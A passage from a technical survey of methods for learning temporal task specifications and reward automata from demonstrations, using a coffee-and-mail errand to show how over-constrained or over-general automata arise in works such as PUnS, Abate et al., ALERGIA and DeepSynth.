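The conditional form of the rules could also explain the extra rule. If a menu has no fork, "fork before spoon" holds automatically, and the formula still gets a doubling. Suppose that only 20 of the 71 settings needed both pieces. Participants would have put the fork first in 16 of those 20, which is a clear habit but hardly a rule. If each violation cancelled four doublings, these 20 settings would leave the odds even, and all the evidence for the rule would come from the other 51, which don't test it. The four counted violations might also include settings with no fork to place. The rule would hold in those settings, so there would be fewer real violations, or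 none. The published results do not separate these cases.

### When an extra order is harmless

Shah and colleagues write that extra ordering rules over-constrain a problem but do not cause incorrect behaviour. For an agent carrying out the task, this is true if the formula also contains every genuine rule and the agent can satisfy it. Adding a clause with "and" can only remove acceptable runs, so any run that satisfies the longer formula also satisfies the true one. A robot that always places the fork before the spoon still sets a correct table. The true rules allow 6,720 orders of the eight pieces, and the extra rule reduces that to 3,360.

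The remark doesn't hold when circumstances make the extra order impossible. In the nine-square corridor, for instance, an agent on square 8 cannot succeed under a coffee-first rule this strict. At the table, the spoon would have to wait if the fork were still in the dishwasher. Following an extra order can also take longer, which may matter as much as correctness.

It also fails when someone uses the formula to judge other agents. Shah and colleagues did this with 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which a mission commander had marked as achieving or failing three objectives. For the objective of destroying an assigned target, the forest prior scored 0.66 on F1, which combines precision and recall, against 0.71 for sets of chains. They suggest that the forest prior's longer chains led it to reject more successful missions.

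A further test used sets of chains and trained only on successes. The formula for the same objective rejected every failed mission, but it also rejected some successful ones, which lowered its F1 score to 0.66. The learned formulas also required other events that only coincided with success. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, but its formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, because they usually did so in successful missions.

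### Planning for 25 formulas at once

An agent runs less risk of acting on a wrong rule if it doesn't commit to a single formula. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, keep the whole posterior and build one reward machine from it. Each state of the machine records what remains of every candidate formula. Once every formula has been decided, the machine adds the probabilities of the satisfied formulas and subtracts those of the others. They call this the minimum-regret criterion.

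Suppose the posterior gives 0.7 to the true errand and 0.3 to the coffee-first version. A coffee-first run satisfies both and earns 1. A mail-first run earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whereas the chain alone would give it nothing. The agent on square 8 of the corridor now has a reason to run the errand. But if the probabilities are reversed, finishing mail-first earns −0.4. An unfinished run earns 0, so the agent does better by never going to the office.

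Shah and colleagues also tried acting on only the most likely formula, and tried a chance-constrained criterion that drops the least likely formulas up to a total probability of δ. The posterior they used, inferred from 30 of the table settings, contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most likely. For each criterion they trained an agent and simulated 20,000 table settings.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Machine states | Runs that broke the true order | Different orders produced |
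|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the real precedence constraints, so the agent that relied on it set the table wrongly about half the time. The extra rule "fork before spoon" is the opposite error, and it came from the same method and recordings. Keeping even three formulas almost eliminated the wrong settings, although the true formula was not among the three.

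The minimum-regret agent gave up variety, using at most 29 per cent of the 6,720 valid orders. The number of runs was not the limit, since an agent choosing among all the valid orders at random would have produced about 6,400 different ones in 20,000 runs. The minimum-regret agent favoured orders that satisfied as many candidate formulas as possible, including formulas with extra rules. This is sensible when a mistake is worse than a detour, but it keeps the agent from trying the orders that would show an extra rule to be false.

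### Testing a suspected rule

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, use the same kind of machine to find out which rules the task actually requires. The robot performs the run whose acceptability is most uncertain under its current posterior, rather than a safe one, and a teacher accepts or rejects it. For the errand, it might fetch the mail first and ask whether that was acceptable. If the teacher accepted the run, that would be strong evidence against the chain. If the teacher rejected it, the robot would have a failed example, which successful demonstrations cannot provide.

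In simulations, this approach recovered the intended rules at least as well as learning from demonstrations alone. In a study where people taught a robot to set a table, the inferred rules had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The method assumes that the teacher's verdicts are always right. It also requires the robot to risk an unacceptable run, which is fine for setting a table but not for dangerous tasks.

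A designer can also get the missing order from the demonstrators by rearranging the environment. Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023), in *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, build on the 2018 inference method and point out that it needs diverse demonstrations to avoid an over-constrained formula. Non-experts have no particular reason to vary their behavior when the environment stays the same. The software therefore picks a sequence that contradicts the orders it currently rates as most probable, and places the goals along a short route in that sequence. If coffee has come before mail in every errand so far, it puts the mail between the starting point and the coffee machine. Someone who can get either first will probably pick up the mail on the way, while someone who must get coffee first will walk past it.

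Sobti and colleagues tested this method with 20 people, who gave 600 demonstrations of four tasks on a two-dimensional interface. It always reached a low error within 10 demonstrations and needed fewer than the approaches they compared it with. It relies on people taking roughly the shortest route and on the designer being able to move the goals, which is easier on a screen than in a building.

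## When the floor plan dictates the order: learning a task in one house

Sobti and colleagues rearrange the goals, which is impossible in a building with fixed walls. If the only way to the mailroom runs past the coffee machine, every run has coffee before mail, no matter how many runs the software records. Even an agent that explores at random and receives the true reward can't produce a mail-first run, so it can't find out that this order is also rewarded. In *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022) call it environmental bias when a learned automaton requires something because of the training environment's layout rather than the task. They prove that an agent cannot in general detect the bias from inside that environment, and they propose a partial repair.

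### Coffee, a guest, the television and the stairs

The example is a house of 5 by 5 squares. The agent must fetch coffee, serve it to a guest on the couch, turn on the television and climb the stairs, in that order. It receives a reward only when it completes the whole sequence. Some squares have labels that do not matter to the task, such as carpet. The true automaton has five states, from "nothing done" to "finished".

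At each step the agent observes its square, the labels there and its reward, but not the state of the automaton. The agent initially has no information about the layout or the task, and the software learns both in three stages.

The first step builds a combined model of the house and the task. Its states are pairs (s, u), as in Q-learning with a reward machine, except that u is now hidden. The agent wanders at random while the software estimates how it moves between squares. The software then makes one copy of this map for each automaton state the task might need, and adds a small probability of moving from any copy to any other. The Baum-Welch algorithm, a standard method for fitting models with hidden states, adjusts these probabilities to make the recorded squares and rewards more likely. In a well-fitted model, stepping onto the coffee square moves the agent from the first copy of the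 house to the second.

The second step extracts the automaton. An automaton responds only to labels, so if two moves from the same pair (s, u) lead to squares with the same label, they must also lead to the same automaton state. The software merges the pairs at the ends of such moves and repeats this until no more can be merged. The third step looks for labels that the automaton requires only because of the layout.

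Nearly all the computing time goes into the first step. For the 5 by 5 house and the five-state automaton, that step took about 19 hours on 2,000 episodes of 140 steps each. Extracting the automaton took 0.43 seconds, and removing environmental bias took less than a thousandth of a second.

### Automata that no run can tell apart

A trace is attainable in a house if some walk through the house produces it. Abate and colleagues define the MDP-restricted automaton as the part of the true automaton that attainable traces pass through. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an environment. They prove that an agent can learn this part but may be unable to learn the rest, even if it sees the hidden automaton state at every step.

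In one very small house, the coffee-and-mail errand takes place on four squares in a row: the office, the hall, the coffee machine and the mailroom. The agent starts in the hall, so it always passes the coffee machine before it reaches the mailroom. The two-route machine has a state for having only the mail, which the agent can never reach in this house. Removing that state and its transitions leaves the chain, so the chain is the attainable part of the correct automaton.

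The agent can observe how the chain should respond in every case except when mail comes first. For example, it can walk into the office empty-handed and find that it can still complete the errand, or pass the coffee machine again on the way back from the mailroom and find that this does no harm. Even so, at least four ways of completing the automaton fit everything that can happen in the house.

| Response if mail comes first | Task that the automaton rewards |
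|---|---|
| Ignore it | Coffee, then mail, then office |
| Fail the run | The same, but any visit to the mail before the coffee is fatal |
| Remember it and wait for coffee | Coffee and mail in either order, then office |
| Advance as if the agent had both | Mail, then office, with coffee optional |

Abate and colleagues' non-uniqueness theorem covers this situation. It says that for a true automaton A in an environment M, there can be a different automaton A′ such that

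M ⊗ A ≅ M ⊗ A′.

Here M ⊗ A is the combined model of environment and task. The sign ≅ means that the two models are observationally equivalent, so both assign the same probability to every sequence of squares and rewards, whatever actions the agent takes. The two automata may accept different sets of traces, as long as they agree on the attainable ones.

The proof uses the 5 by 5 house as a counterexample to uniqueness. In this house, one label lies behind another, so every path to the inner label crosses the outer one immediately beforehand. The true automaton requires only the inner label, while A′ requires the outer label and then the inner one. Every walk in the house that satisfies one automaton also satisfies the other, so the agent gets its reward in the same runs with either one.

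It is therefore impossible, in general, to verify that a learned automaton is the true one, even with perfect knowledge of M and M ⊗ A. More episodes in the same house do not help. Learners that revise their hypothesis whenever a reward contradicts it have the same limitation, because no reward in this house contradicts the chain.

The corollary concerns evidence from the environment, and a person who knows the errand has other evidence. Abate and colleagues list as an advantage of automata that people can read them and check for mistakes. Such a check would probably catch a superfluous carpet, but a reader could easily miss an unnecessary order such as "coffee, then mail" because it looks like a sensible instruction.

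### Deleting a label and checking the records

Because the automata fit the rewards equally well, Abate and colleagues add a preference for the one that uses the fewest labels. The software tests whether each label affects the task. It merges any two states connected by a transition on that label, then runs every recorded trace through the merged automaton. If the automaton still accepts and rejects the right traces, the software drops the label.

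Suppose that carpet surrounds the television. The learned automaton then requires the guest, the carpet, the television and the stairs, in that order, once the agent has the coffee. To test whether the carpet requirement is needed, the software merges the states before and after it, so that the television comes next after the guest. Every recorded run that reached the television had crossed the carpet, so the merged automaton classifies all of them as before, and the software removes the requirement. The repaired automaton can give a reward in a house with no carpet, where the original never could.

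Abate and colleagues point out that the test removes only labels that never matter. Suppose the only coffee machine stands at the foot of the stairs, where the agent has to pass it on the way up. The learned automaton may then require coffee twice, once for the guest and once before the stairs. Deleting coffee altogether fails the test on any recorded run in which the agent reached the guest without coffee, did everything else and earned no reward, so coffee stays in both places. Abate and colleagues suggest a further test for squares that completely surround another label, to see whether the task needs the surrounding label at that particular point.

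The test has a more serious weakness when the label matters but the house makes it look redundant, which happens if the software applies the test to the chain from the four-square house.

| Label guessed irrelevant | Merged automaton rewards | Recorded run that would refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Mail, then office | None is possible in this house |
| Mail | Coffee, then office | c, o with no reward |
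| Office | Coffee, then mail | c, m with no reward yet |

The software drops the coffee label, even though the errand requires coffee. No recorded run can reveal the mistake, because the agent passed the coffee machine before every visit to the mailroom. The evidence for deleting coffee is exactly as good as the evidence for deleting the carpet around the television. A preference for fewer labels correctly removes the carpet but also removes the coffee, so the repaired automaton now rewards an incomplete errand.

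Recording too few runs can cause further mistakes. The software keeps mail as a requirement only if it has recorded a run in which the agent took coffee to the office and received no reward. Abate and colleagues chose episode lengths that let the agent succeed in 20 to 50 per cent of episodes on average, which left plenty of failures to check against. However, recording more runs in the same house would not have made the software keep coffee as a requirement.

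The test also cannot turn the chain into the two-route machine, because it only merges states and the two-route machine has one more state than the chain. It can either keep the coffee requirement along with the extra ordering requirement, or delete both. Neither result is right when the task needs two things and the layout has imposed an order on them.

### The same errand behind different doors

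These automata all give correct rewards in the training house, so the difference matters only when somebody uses them elsewhere. Consider three other houses.

In the swapped house, the squares in the row are the office, the hall, the mailroom and the coffee machine, in that order. The shortest errand takes five steps and passes through the mailroom twice, once on the way to the coffee machine and once on the way back.

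In the open-hall house, builders have blocked the passage between the coffee machine and the mailroom and added a door from the hall to the mailroom. The agent can now reach the coffee, the mail and the office directly from the hall, and the errand takes five steps in either order.

The back-door house is the swapped house with an extra door between the coffee machine and the office. The agent can walk from the hall through the mailroom and past the coffee machine to the office in three steps.

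| House and run | True errand | Chain, early mail ignored | Chain, early mail fails | Automaton without coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training house: c, m, c, o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped: m, c, m, o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Open hall: c, m, o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open hall: m, c, o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Back door: m, c, o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any of the new houses: m, o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The chain that ignores early mail works in the swapped house only because the layout forces the agent to cross the mailroom again on its way out. If the chain instead treats early mail as a failure, the agent can't earn any reward in the swapped house, since it must cross the mailroom to reach the coffee. In the back-door house, an agent trained on either version of the chain needs five steps to earn its reward instead of three.

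The automaton that doesn't require coffee rewards every valid run, but it also rewards an agent that brings only the mail. In the swapped and open-hall houses, skipping the coffee saves two of the five steps, so an agent that prefers quick rewards will learn to skip it. A designer who tests this automaton only on correct errands won't detect the problem.

Abate and colleagues present removing environmental bias as a way to improve transfer, but they did not test whether an automaton learned in one house works in another. Their experiments measured how long the software took to learn in grids of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 squares. In an appendix, they describe an agent that moves from a small grid with carpets to one without, and say it would find that the old automaton still applies, but they report no results for this example.

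They also suggest that when the environment changes, the agent should relearn the affected part of the combined model and extract the automaton again. This can correct a biased automaton if the new house provides the true reward and allows a run on which the candidate automata predict different rewards. The swapped house would not expose the chain that ignores early mail, because that chain predicts every reward there correctly, as it does in the training house. The open-hall house would expose it the first time m, c, o occurs. A designer who can add a second training environment should therefore choose one that makes new orders possible, since a floor plan that looks different may still allow only the same orders.

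Other work on transfer assumes that the automaton is correct. *RLAF* (2025) argues that an agent needs less experience to learn a task in a larger environment if it has already learned the task in a smaller one. The saving grows with the ratio of the environments' dimensions. The agent reuses value estimates attached to the automaton's transitions, which do not depend on where things are on the map. The argument assumes that both environments share the same automaton. The true errand has the same automaton in all four houses, but a chain learned in the training house does not represent the true errand, so transferring its values would also transfer the coffee-first preference.

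### When a demonstrator's whole policy is available

An observer who never sees a reward can still learn something from what a demonstrator would do in rare situations. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses such information, given as the demonstrator's action probabilities after each possible history of events.

If the demonstrator acts differently on the same square after two different histories, those histories must have led to different states of the reward machine. The software collects all such pairs of histories. A logic solver then searches for a machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different states, starting with a single state and adding one at a time until a machine fits. A final step computes reward values that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

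Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u² are long enough, where |S| is the number of squares and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. In the proof, they run the true machine and a learned one side by side on the map. There are at most |S| × u² combinations of a square and a state from each machine, so any longer history must visit some combination twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination and already contains the information.

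In practice, far shorter histories can be enough, and the floor plan affects how short they can be. In one experiment, the demonstrator patrolled four rooms, A, B, C and D, in that order. The rooms filled a 4 by 4 grid and the machine had four states, so the length given by the theorem was 256, but a length of 6 was enough to recover the machine. The solver found six solutions, which differed only in the names of the states.

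Shehab and colleagues then put a hallway, H, between the rooms on a 3 by 3 grid. The task was the same, and the smaller grid lowered the theoretical bound to 144. But the shortest history that reached the last stage of the patrol grew from A, B, C to A, H, B, H, C. They recovered the machine with histories of length 9, and the number of pairs the solver had to keep apart rose from 7,264 to 241,435.

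Longer histories don't help determine transitions that the environment rules out. The solver has to give every state a response to every event, but its constraints all come from histories that can occur. Where no history constrains a response, the solver can choose any response that keeps the known pairs apart. Shehab and colleagues therefore guarantee the machine only up to policy equivalence.

For the errand in the four-square training house, this guarantee allows the same mistake as the label-removal test. A demonstrator in the hall who still needs the mail walks towards the coffee machine whether or not they already have coffee, because the mailroom lies beyond it. Their behaviour is therefore the same in the "nothing" and "coffee only" states. The solver looks for the smallest machine, so it merges these two states and rewards m, o. The result is the only machine of that size that fits,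 apart from the names of its states. A designer could wrongly conclude that the data identify the task, when they show only how to behave in that house.

A robot can also behave the same way after two different histories, even when both are possible. In one of Shehab and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to stack blocks in two arrangements, one after the other, while avoiding a bad arrangement that gave a small immediate reward and then no further reward. After either success or failure, no action could change the robot's future reward, so it acted at random. The method recovered a three-state machine, one state fewer than the true machine, that did not distinguish success from failure. When the researchers allowed four states, more than 1,000 solutions fitted the same data. A machine like this may be good enough for imitating the robot, but it would be unreliable for judging whether another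 robot had succeeded.

Real observers have a limited number of demonstrations, not exact probabilities. Shehab and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the demonstrations and keep a pair of histories only if the difference in behaviour is statistically convincing. Some of these pairs will still be wrong, so the solver is allowed to violate as few of them as possible. For a task with three block arrangements in a fixed order, 1,000 demonstrations left 24 solutions and 5,000 left four. A million left two, which were the true machine under two sets of names.

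The task with the bad arrangement still had four solutions after a million demonstrations, and two of them wrongly ignored the bad arrangement at one stage. One possible history would have excluded those two, but the robot rarely produced it because it behaved randomly after the bad arrangement. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to touch blue, yellow and red targets in that order. Two machines remained after a million demonstrations, and removing every mistaken pair left the same two.

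### Asking about the histories that matter

If a history is rare but possible, an observer can ask about it directly, as Shehab and colleagues do in their 2026 work on active inference. Their software has to infer both the labels and the machine from the squares the demonstrator visits and what the demonstrator would do next.

The software begins with short histories and collects candidate machines that fit them. It then searches for pairs of slightly longer walks that end on the same square and divide the candidates as evenly as possible. Ideally, the two walks lead to the same machine state in half the candidates and to different states in the rest. The software looks up what the demonstrator would do after each walk. If the actions differ, it can eliminate every candidate in which both walks lead to the same state. It adds the new pair to the solver's constraints, extends the walks by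 a step and repeats the process.

The method was much more efficient than choosing walks at random. One task was to carry goods between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Histories of length 3 left more than 150,000 candidates, of which the researchers kept 10,000. They sampled 100 of these in each round and examined up to 250 pairs. All 15 trials had found the true machine and labels by length 12, while random choice had made no useful progress by length 20.

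In the four-room patrol, the active method started with 1,152 candidates. With 200 sampled per round, it had found the answer in 29 of 30 trials by length 13, while random choice still left an average of 378 candidates. The active method stored about 292,000 pairs of histories at that length, whereas an exhaustive search had already produced 414 million at length 9.

A longer walk can eliminate candidates even if its extra steps leave the true machine in the same state. Suppose a demonstrator who already has coffee and mail passes the coffee machine again. The true machine's state doesn't change, and the demonstrator still heads for the office. That rules out any candidate in which a second visit to the coffee machine sends the agent back to the start of the errand. Shehab and colleagues justify selective search by claiming that such walks can't eliminate candidates, but their method doesn't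 depend on this claim, because it ranks walks by how much the candidates disagree about them.

Active inference could resolve cases like the bad block arrangement, where the history that would settle the question is possible but rare. It cannot generate histories that a wall makes impossible, because all its walks follow the existing map. In the four-square house, the coffee may not appear as an event in the learned automaton. Passing that square never changes what the demonstrator does next, so the software has no basis for labeling it differently from an empty one.

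The current method also stops early only when the remaining candidates differ only in their names, which may never happen in a house with unattainable transitions. Shehab and colleagues suggest that future versions could stop once all the candidates produce the same behaviour in the given environment. This would save computing time, but a designer who plans to use the machine elsewhere should keep the surviving candidates and compare them. If the candidates give different results for a trace, the designer can ask someone who knows the task which is correct, or open another door in the house to gather more evidence.

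## Merge thresholds: DeepSynth and probabilistic automata

Opening another door gives the software a new trace, but whether that improves the learned automaton depends on how the software generalises. Many learners start from the prefix tree, which accepts exactly the recorded traces, and merge states that look alike. A merge threshold sets how alike two states must look. A designer whose automaton is too narrow might try a looser threshold, but that cannot add an order that nobody recorded. If the recordings include a few runs in the other order, a loose threshold can make the automaton reward unfinished errands instead.

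### Every way to merge one recording

For the single trace c, m, o, the prefix tree has four states: nothing done, coffee only, both items, and delivered. When the software merges two states, the merged state has the transitions of both. If both had a transition on the same event, the destinations must also merge, because each state in a deterministic automaton can have only one transition per event. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025) call this an implied merge in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, which describes an open-source library for learning automata. Each event occurs only once in this tree, so no merge implies another. The four states give six pairs to try.

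| States merged | Traces accepted afterwards | Incomplete errand rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing and coffee only | Any number of c's, then m, o | m, o |
| Nothing and both items | Any number of c, m pairs, then o | o |
| Nothing and delivered | c, m, o any number of times, or not at all | The empty trace |
| Coffee only and both items | c, any number of m's, then o | c, o |
| Coffee only and delivered | c, then any number of m, o pairs | c |
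| Both items and delivered | c, m, then any number of o's | c, m |

Under the strict convention, all six automata still reject m, c, o. The software can also merge more than two states, which brings the total to 14 automata. Further merging never removes an accepted trace, so each of the 14 rewards at least one incomplete errand from the table. Only two accept m, c, o. One merges the first three states and also rewards an agent that walks into the office empty-handed. The other merges all four states and accepts every trace.

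Under the lenient convention, more of the merged automata accept m, c, o. For instance, if the software merges "nothing" with "coffee only", the automaton moves forward on m, ignores c and finishes on o. But it also finishes on m, o. No threshold can produce a correct automaton for the errand from this recording, because every available merge creates one that rewards unfinished work.

### The ALERGIA test

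With more recordings, software can compare how often each event follows each state. Carrasco and Oncina (1994) introduced a well-known method of this kind, ALERGIA, in *Learning Stochastic Regular Grammars by Means of a State Merging Method*. It learns a probabilistic automaton, whose transitions carry probabilities estimated from the recordings. Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2022) give the test in *FlexFringe*, which describes a software package for state merging. Two states may merge if, for every possible next event,

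|f₁ − f₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recordings that reach each state, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of those recordings that continue with the event. Choosing a smaller α raises the bound on the right, which makes merging easier. Smaller counts have the same effect. The designer sets α. The software can apply the same test to the share of recordings that end at each state. It also tests every pair of states that the merge would force together.

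If the recordings contain both orders of the errand, everyone who has only coffee fetches mail next, and everyone who has only mail fetches coffee next. The share that continues with m is 1 in the coffee-only state and 0 in the mail-only state, so the difference is 1, the largest possible. The test keeps the two states separate only if the bound is 1 or less.

| α | Recordings needed at each state, if equal | Bound with counts of 18 and 2 | Result for 18 and 2 |
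|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.53 | May merge |
| 0.05 | 8 | 1.28 | May merge |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.78 | Kept apart |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.58 | Kept apart |

At α = 0.05, at least five of twenty recordings must be mail-first before the test can separate the states. With only two mail-first recordings, separating them would take at least 1,172 coffee-first ones. A single mail-first recording is never enough, because its term in the bound is 1.36 and two frequencies can differ by at most 1.

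If the software merges these two states, the automaton accepts both valid orders but no longer tracks which item the agent has. It rewards c, c, o, so an agent can step on the coffee square twice, skip the mail and collect the reward. These figures apply to one pair of states, but a full run of ALERGIA compares many pairs in a particular order and may merge the mail-only state with a different state first.

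Verwer and Hammerschmidt note that ALERGIA nearly always merges infrequent states, because they never provide enough evidence of a difference. They demonstrate α's effect with 20 traces that all start with event a and end with event b. At FlexFringe's default α of 0.01, the software learned a single state, and an errand automaton with one state would reward anything. At 0.95, it learned a three-state automaton that correctly described the traces.

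Whether raising the setting causes more or less merging depends on the software. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) describes a related algorithm, AALERGIA, whose setting ε works the other way, so that a larger value causes more merging.

### Eight copies of the same errand

The number of recordings matters even if they are all identical. Suppose everyone fetches coffee first. Every state in the tree then has the same count, and any two states differ completely in what comes next. At α = 0.05, every pair passes the test if there are seven recordings or fewer, and any merge produces an automaton that rewards an incomplete errand. With eight or more recordings, every pair fails and the software returns the chain, which rejects m, c, o.

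Repetition has a similar effect on a Bayesian learner, which merges states when the gain in prior probability from a simpler automaton outweighs the loss in fit. *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars by Bayesian Model Merging* points out that a hundred copies of the data multiply the loss in log-likelihood by a hundred, which can prevent a generalisation the learner would make with fewer copies.

On the errand, merging "nothing" with "coffee only" leaves one state from which c and m are equally likely. This reduces the probability of c, m, o from 1 to 1/4. If the prior favours the smaller automaton by 1,000 to 1, the software will merge the states after four identical recordings, because merging makes those recordings only 256 times less likely. It will not merge them after five, when the factor is 1,024. Designers should therefore not assume that repeated demonstrations are harmless.

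### Rare orders and noise

One way to prevent unreliable merges is to set aside rare states. FlexFringe can treat a state as a "sink" if fewer than a chosen number of recordings reach it. It does not consider sinks for merging, and by default it leaves them and everything after them out of the finished automaton. If the minimum is five, the two mail-first recordings are left out and the remaining 18 produce the chain. The automaton no longer rewards c, c, o, but it now withholds reward from m, c, o.

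If the software keeps a rare order, the threshold may therefore cause a wrong merge. If the software discards it as noise, the automaton treats it like an order that nobody demonstrated. Learners built to tolerate unreliable event detectors must also either keep or discard rare orders, and two recordings of an unusual order could be mistakes or the only evidence that the events can happen in any order.

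Von Berg and Aichernig experimented with a simulated car alarm that fails, 10 per cent of the time, to register when someone closes the door of a locked car. They gave several algorithms 200 recordings of 10 to 20 steps each. One of these algorithms, a version of ALERGIA for systems that respond to inputs, merged states too readily and produced the wrong number of them. They describe this as a known problem when data are scarce.

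Another algorithm treated some of the recorded outputs as errors. It allowed small disagreements when merging, then kept only the most common response to each input. It produced a correct model of an alarm without the fault. That would be the right result if the failures were recording errors, but the car really did fail, and the algorithm removed those failures from the model.

Von Berg and Aichernig also tried adding knowledge about the car, by forbidding merges between states that differed in whether the car was locked or its door was open. This left one mistake, in which the state after an unregistered door closing merged with the corresponding normal state. A similar rule for the errand would forbid merging states in which the agent has collected different items, which would keep "coffee only" and "mail only" apart however few recordings there were. But because the rule only forbids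 merges, it could not add a mail-first route if the recordings contained none.

The right test also depends on what the automaton is for. *PrefixGuard* (2026) adapts ALERGIA to warn of failures by agents built on large language models. It compares states by risk, the share of recorded runs that go on to fail within a set number of steps, rather than by how often each event comes next. Two states may merge if their risks are similar and any next event they share also leads to similar risks.

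The coffee-only and mail-only states share no next event in the recordings, so this test could merge them if their risks were similar. That may be fine for a failure warning, but a reward automaton with the same merge would again accept c, c, o. If all the recordings were successful, every risk would be zero and the test would allow every merge.

### DeepSynth and sequences that never occurred

Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2019) use a logic solver instead of a statistical merge test in *DeepSynth*, a method for training agents on games where reward comes only after a long sequence of steps. Image-segmentation software identifies objects on the screen, and an event occurs when the agent's character touches one. As the agent explores, DeepSynth records traces of these events and searches for the smallest automaton that fits them, starting with one state and adding states one at a time.

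In the later journal version, *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2024) describe a setting, l, that can keep the search from stopping at the one-state automaton that accepts every sequence. The software checks whether a candidate automaton allows any sequence of l consecutive events that does not appear in the traces. If it does, the software forbids that sequence and searches again. A larger l keeps the automaton closer to the traces.

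A second setting, w, makes long traces manageable. The software slides a window of w events along each trace and gives the solver only the distinct segments. It then checks whether the automaton accepts the full trace and, if not, adds the missing data. Hasanbeig and colleagues used w = 3 and l = 2, and found that other values of w above 1 gave the same automaton.

Applying the procedure to the errand gives the following results. With w = 3, each trace is a single segment.

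| Recorded orders | l = 1 | l = 2 | l = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, m, o | Accepts everything | Chain | Chain |
| c, m, o and m, c, o | Accepts everything | Accepts both, but also c, o and m, o | Correct two-route machine |

With one recording, m never comes immediately before c, so at l = 2 the software forbids the step that a mail-first errand needs. Raising l from 1 to 2 takes the automaton from accepting everything to accepting only one order, with no useful setting in between.

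With both orders recorded, l = 2 is too loose. The pair c, o appears at the end of m, c, o, so the check allows an agent to take coffee straight to the office. The smallest automaton has one state for "coffee was the latest item", whether or not the agent already has the mail. At l = 3, the check also rejects c, m, c because it never occurred, which rules out this four-state automaton and leaves the correct five-state one.

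In DeepSynth, the task reward comes from the game, not the automaton. The agent also gets a small extra reward for reaching an object it has not yet touched in the current episode. A chain therefore would not stop the game from rewarding m, c, o, and the software can add that sequence if the agent finds it.

An automaton that is too broad still causes trouble because it serves as the agent's memory. If one state covers "mail only" and "both items", the agent cannot tell whether going to the office will earn a reward. Hasanbeig and colleagues explain that each new automaton extends the previous one so that the agent can keep its trained neural networks. New traces can therefore add a missing order but do not remove an incorrect route.

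### What DeepSynth found in games

The main test was the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the character must reach a key, worth 100 points, and then open a door, worth 300. The usual route to the key goes down a ladder, along a rope, down another ladder and past a skull. DeepSynth learned to open the door in about a hundredth as many training iterations as existing approaches. One competing method found the door after 2 million steps, and two others took 100 million and 200 million.

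Earlier methods that infer reward machines from exploration made no progress, and neither did DeepSynth without the extra reward for new objects, so the automaton alone does not explain DeepSynth's success. An agent can't learn an order from traces until it has some reason to explore far enough to produce them.

The agent also found a shortcut to the key that skipped the first ladder and went directly to the rope. An automaton learned from one recording of the usual route would have required the ladder. Exploration gave the software a valid route that a demonstrator might never have shown.

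DeepSynth completed all 22 benchmark tasks, while an ordinary deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) ran out of time on ten. The automaton DeepSynth learned had the same number of states as the true one in 17 tasks and more states in the other five, all of which were Minecraft tasks. Hasanbeig and colleagues say that the automata may contain several ways to complete a task, and that the agent stops using the worse ones as it learns from the game's reward.

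Each Minecraft task has one required sequence, such as wood, grass, iron and then the craft table, so an automaton that learns that sequence is correct. These results therefore do not show how well DeepSynth handles tasks that allow more than one order. The bridge tasks that Varricchione and colleagues used would be a better test, because each kind of bridge has two valid orders.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also compared their solver with MINT, a state-merging tool, on traces from the Minecraft tasks. MINT was faster, but depending on its settings, its automata were either very large or too general, in extreme cases with a single state. The smallest of MINT's best-fitting automata had 49 states for one task and 14 for another, while DeepSynth's had six and five. A small automaton is easier to learn with, but its size does not determine whether it accepts the right orders.

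### Merging by completed subgoals

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) avoid the problem of rare states. Their software clusters the situations in demonstrations to find subgoals, such as a block reaching its place. Each state of the automaton is the set of subgoals completed so far. The automaton contains only demonstrated transitions, as in their work on video, but here each one also has a probability that represents the experts' preferences.

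On the errand, fetching coffee then mail leads to the same state as fetching mail then coffee, because the agent ends up with the same items. "Coffee only" and "mail only" are different sets, so they remain separate states, and a single mail-first demonstration is enough to add the second route. With 18 coffee-first and two mail-first demonstrations, the estimated probabilities of the two first steps would be 0.9 and 0.1, and both would remain available. But if all the demonstrations are coffee-first, the automaton is still the coffee-first chain.

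Using sets can also make the automaton accept orders that nobody demonstrated. Suppose one person completes four subgoals in the order a, b, c, d and another uses b, a, d, c. Both pass through the set {a, b}, so the automaton also accepts a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d. This is safe for any task defined by a partial order, because which subgoals may come next depends only on which are complete. It doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed when there are only two or three free subgoals, but with more than three it does, and the reduction grows with the number of free subgoals.

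| Free subgoals | Valid orders | Fewest demonstrations that cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 30 |
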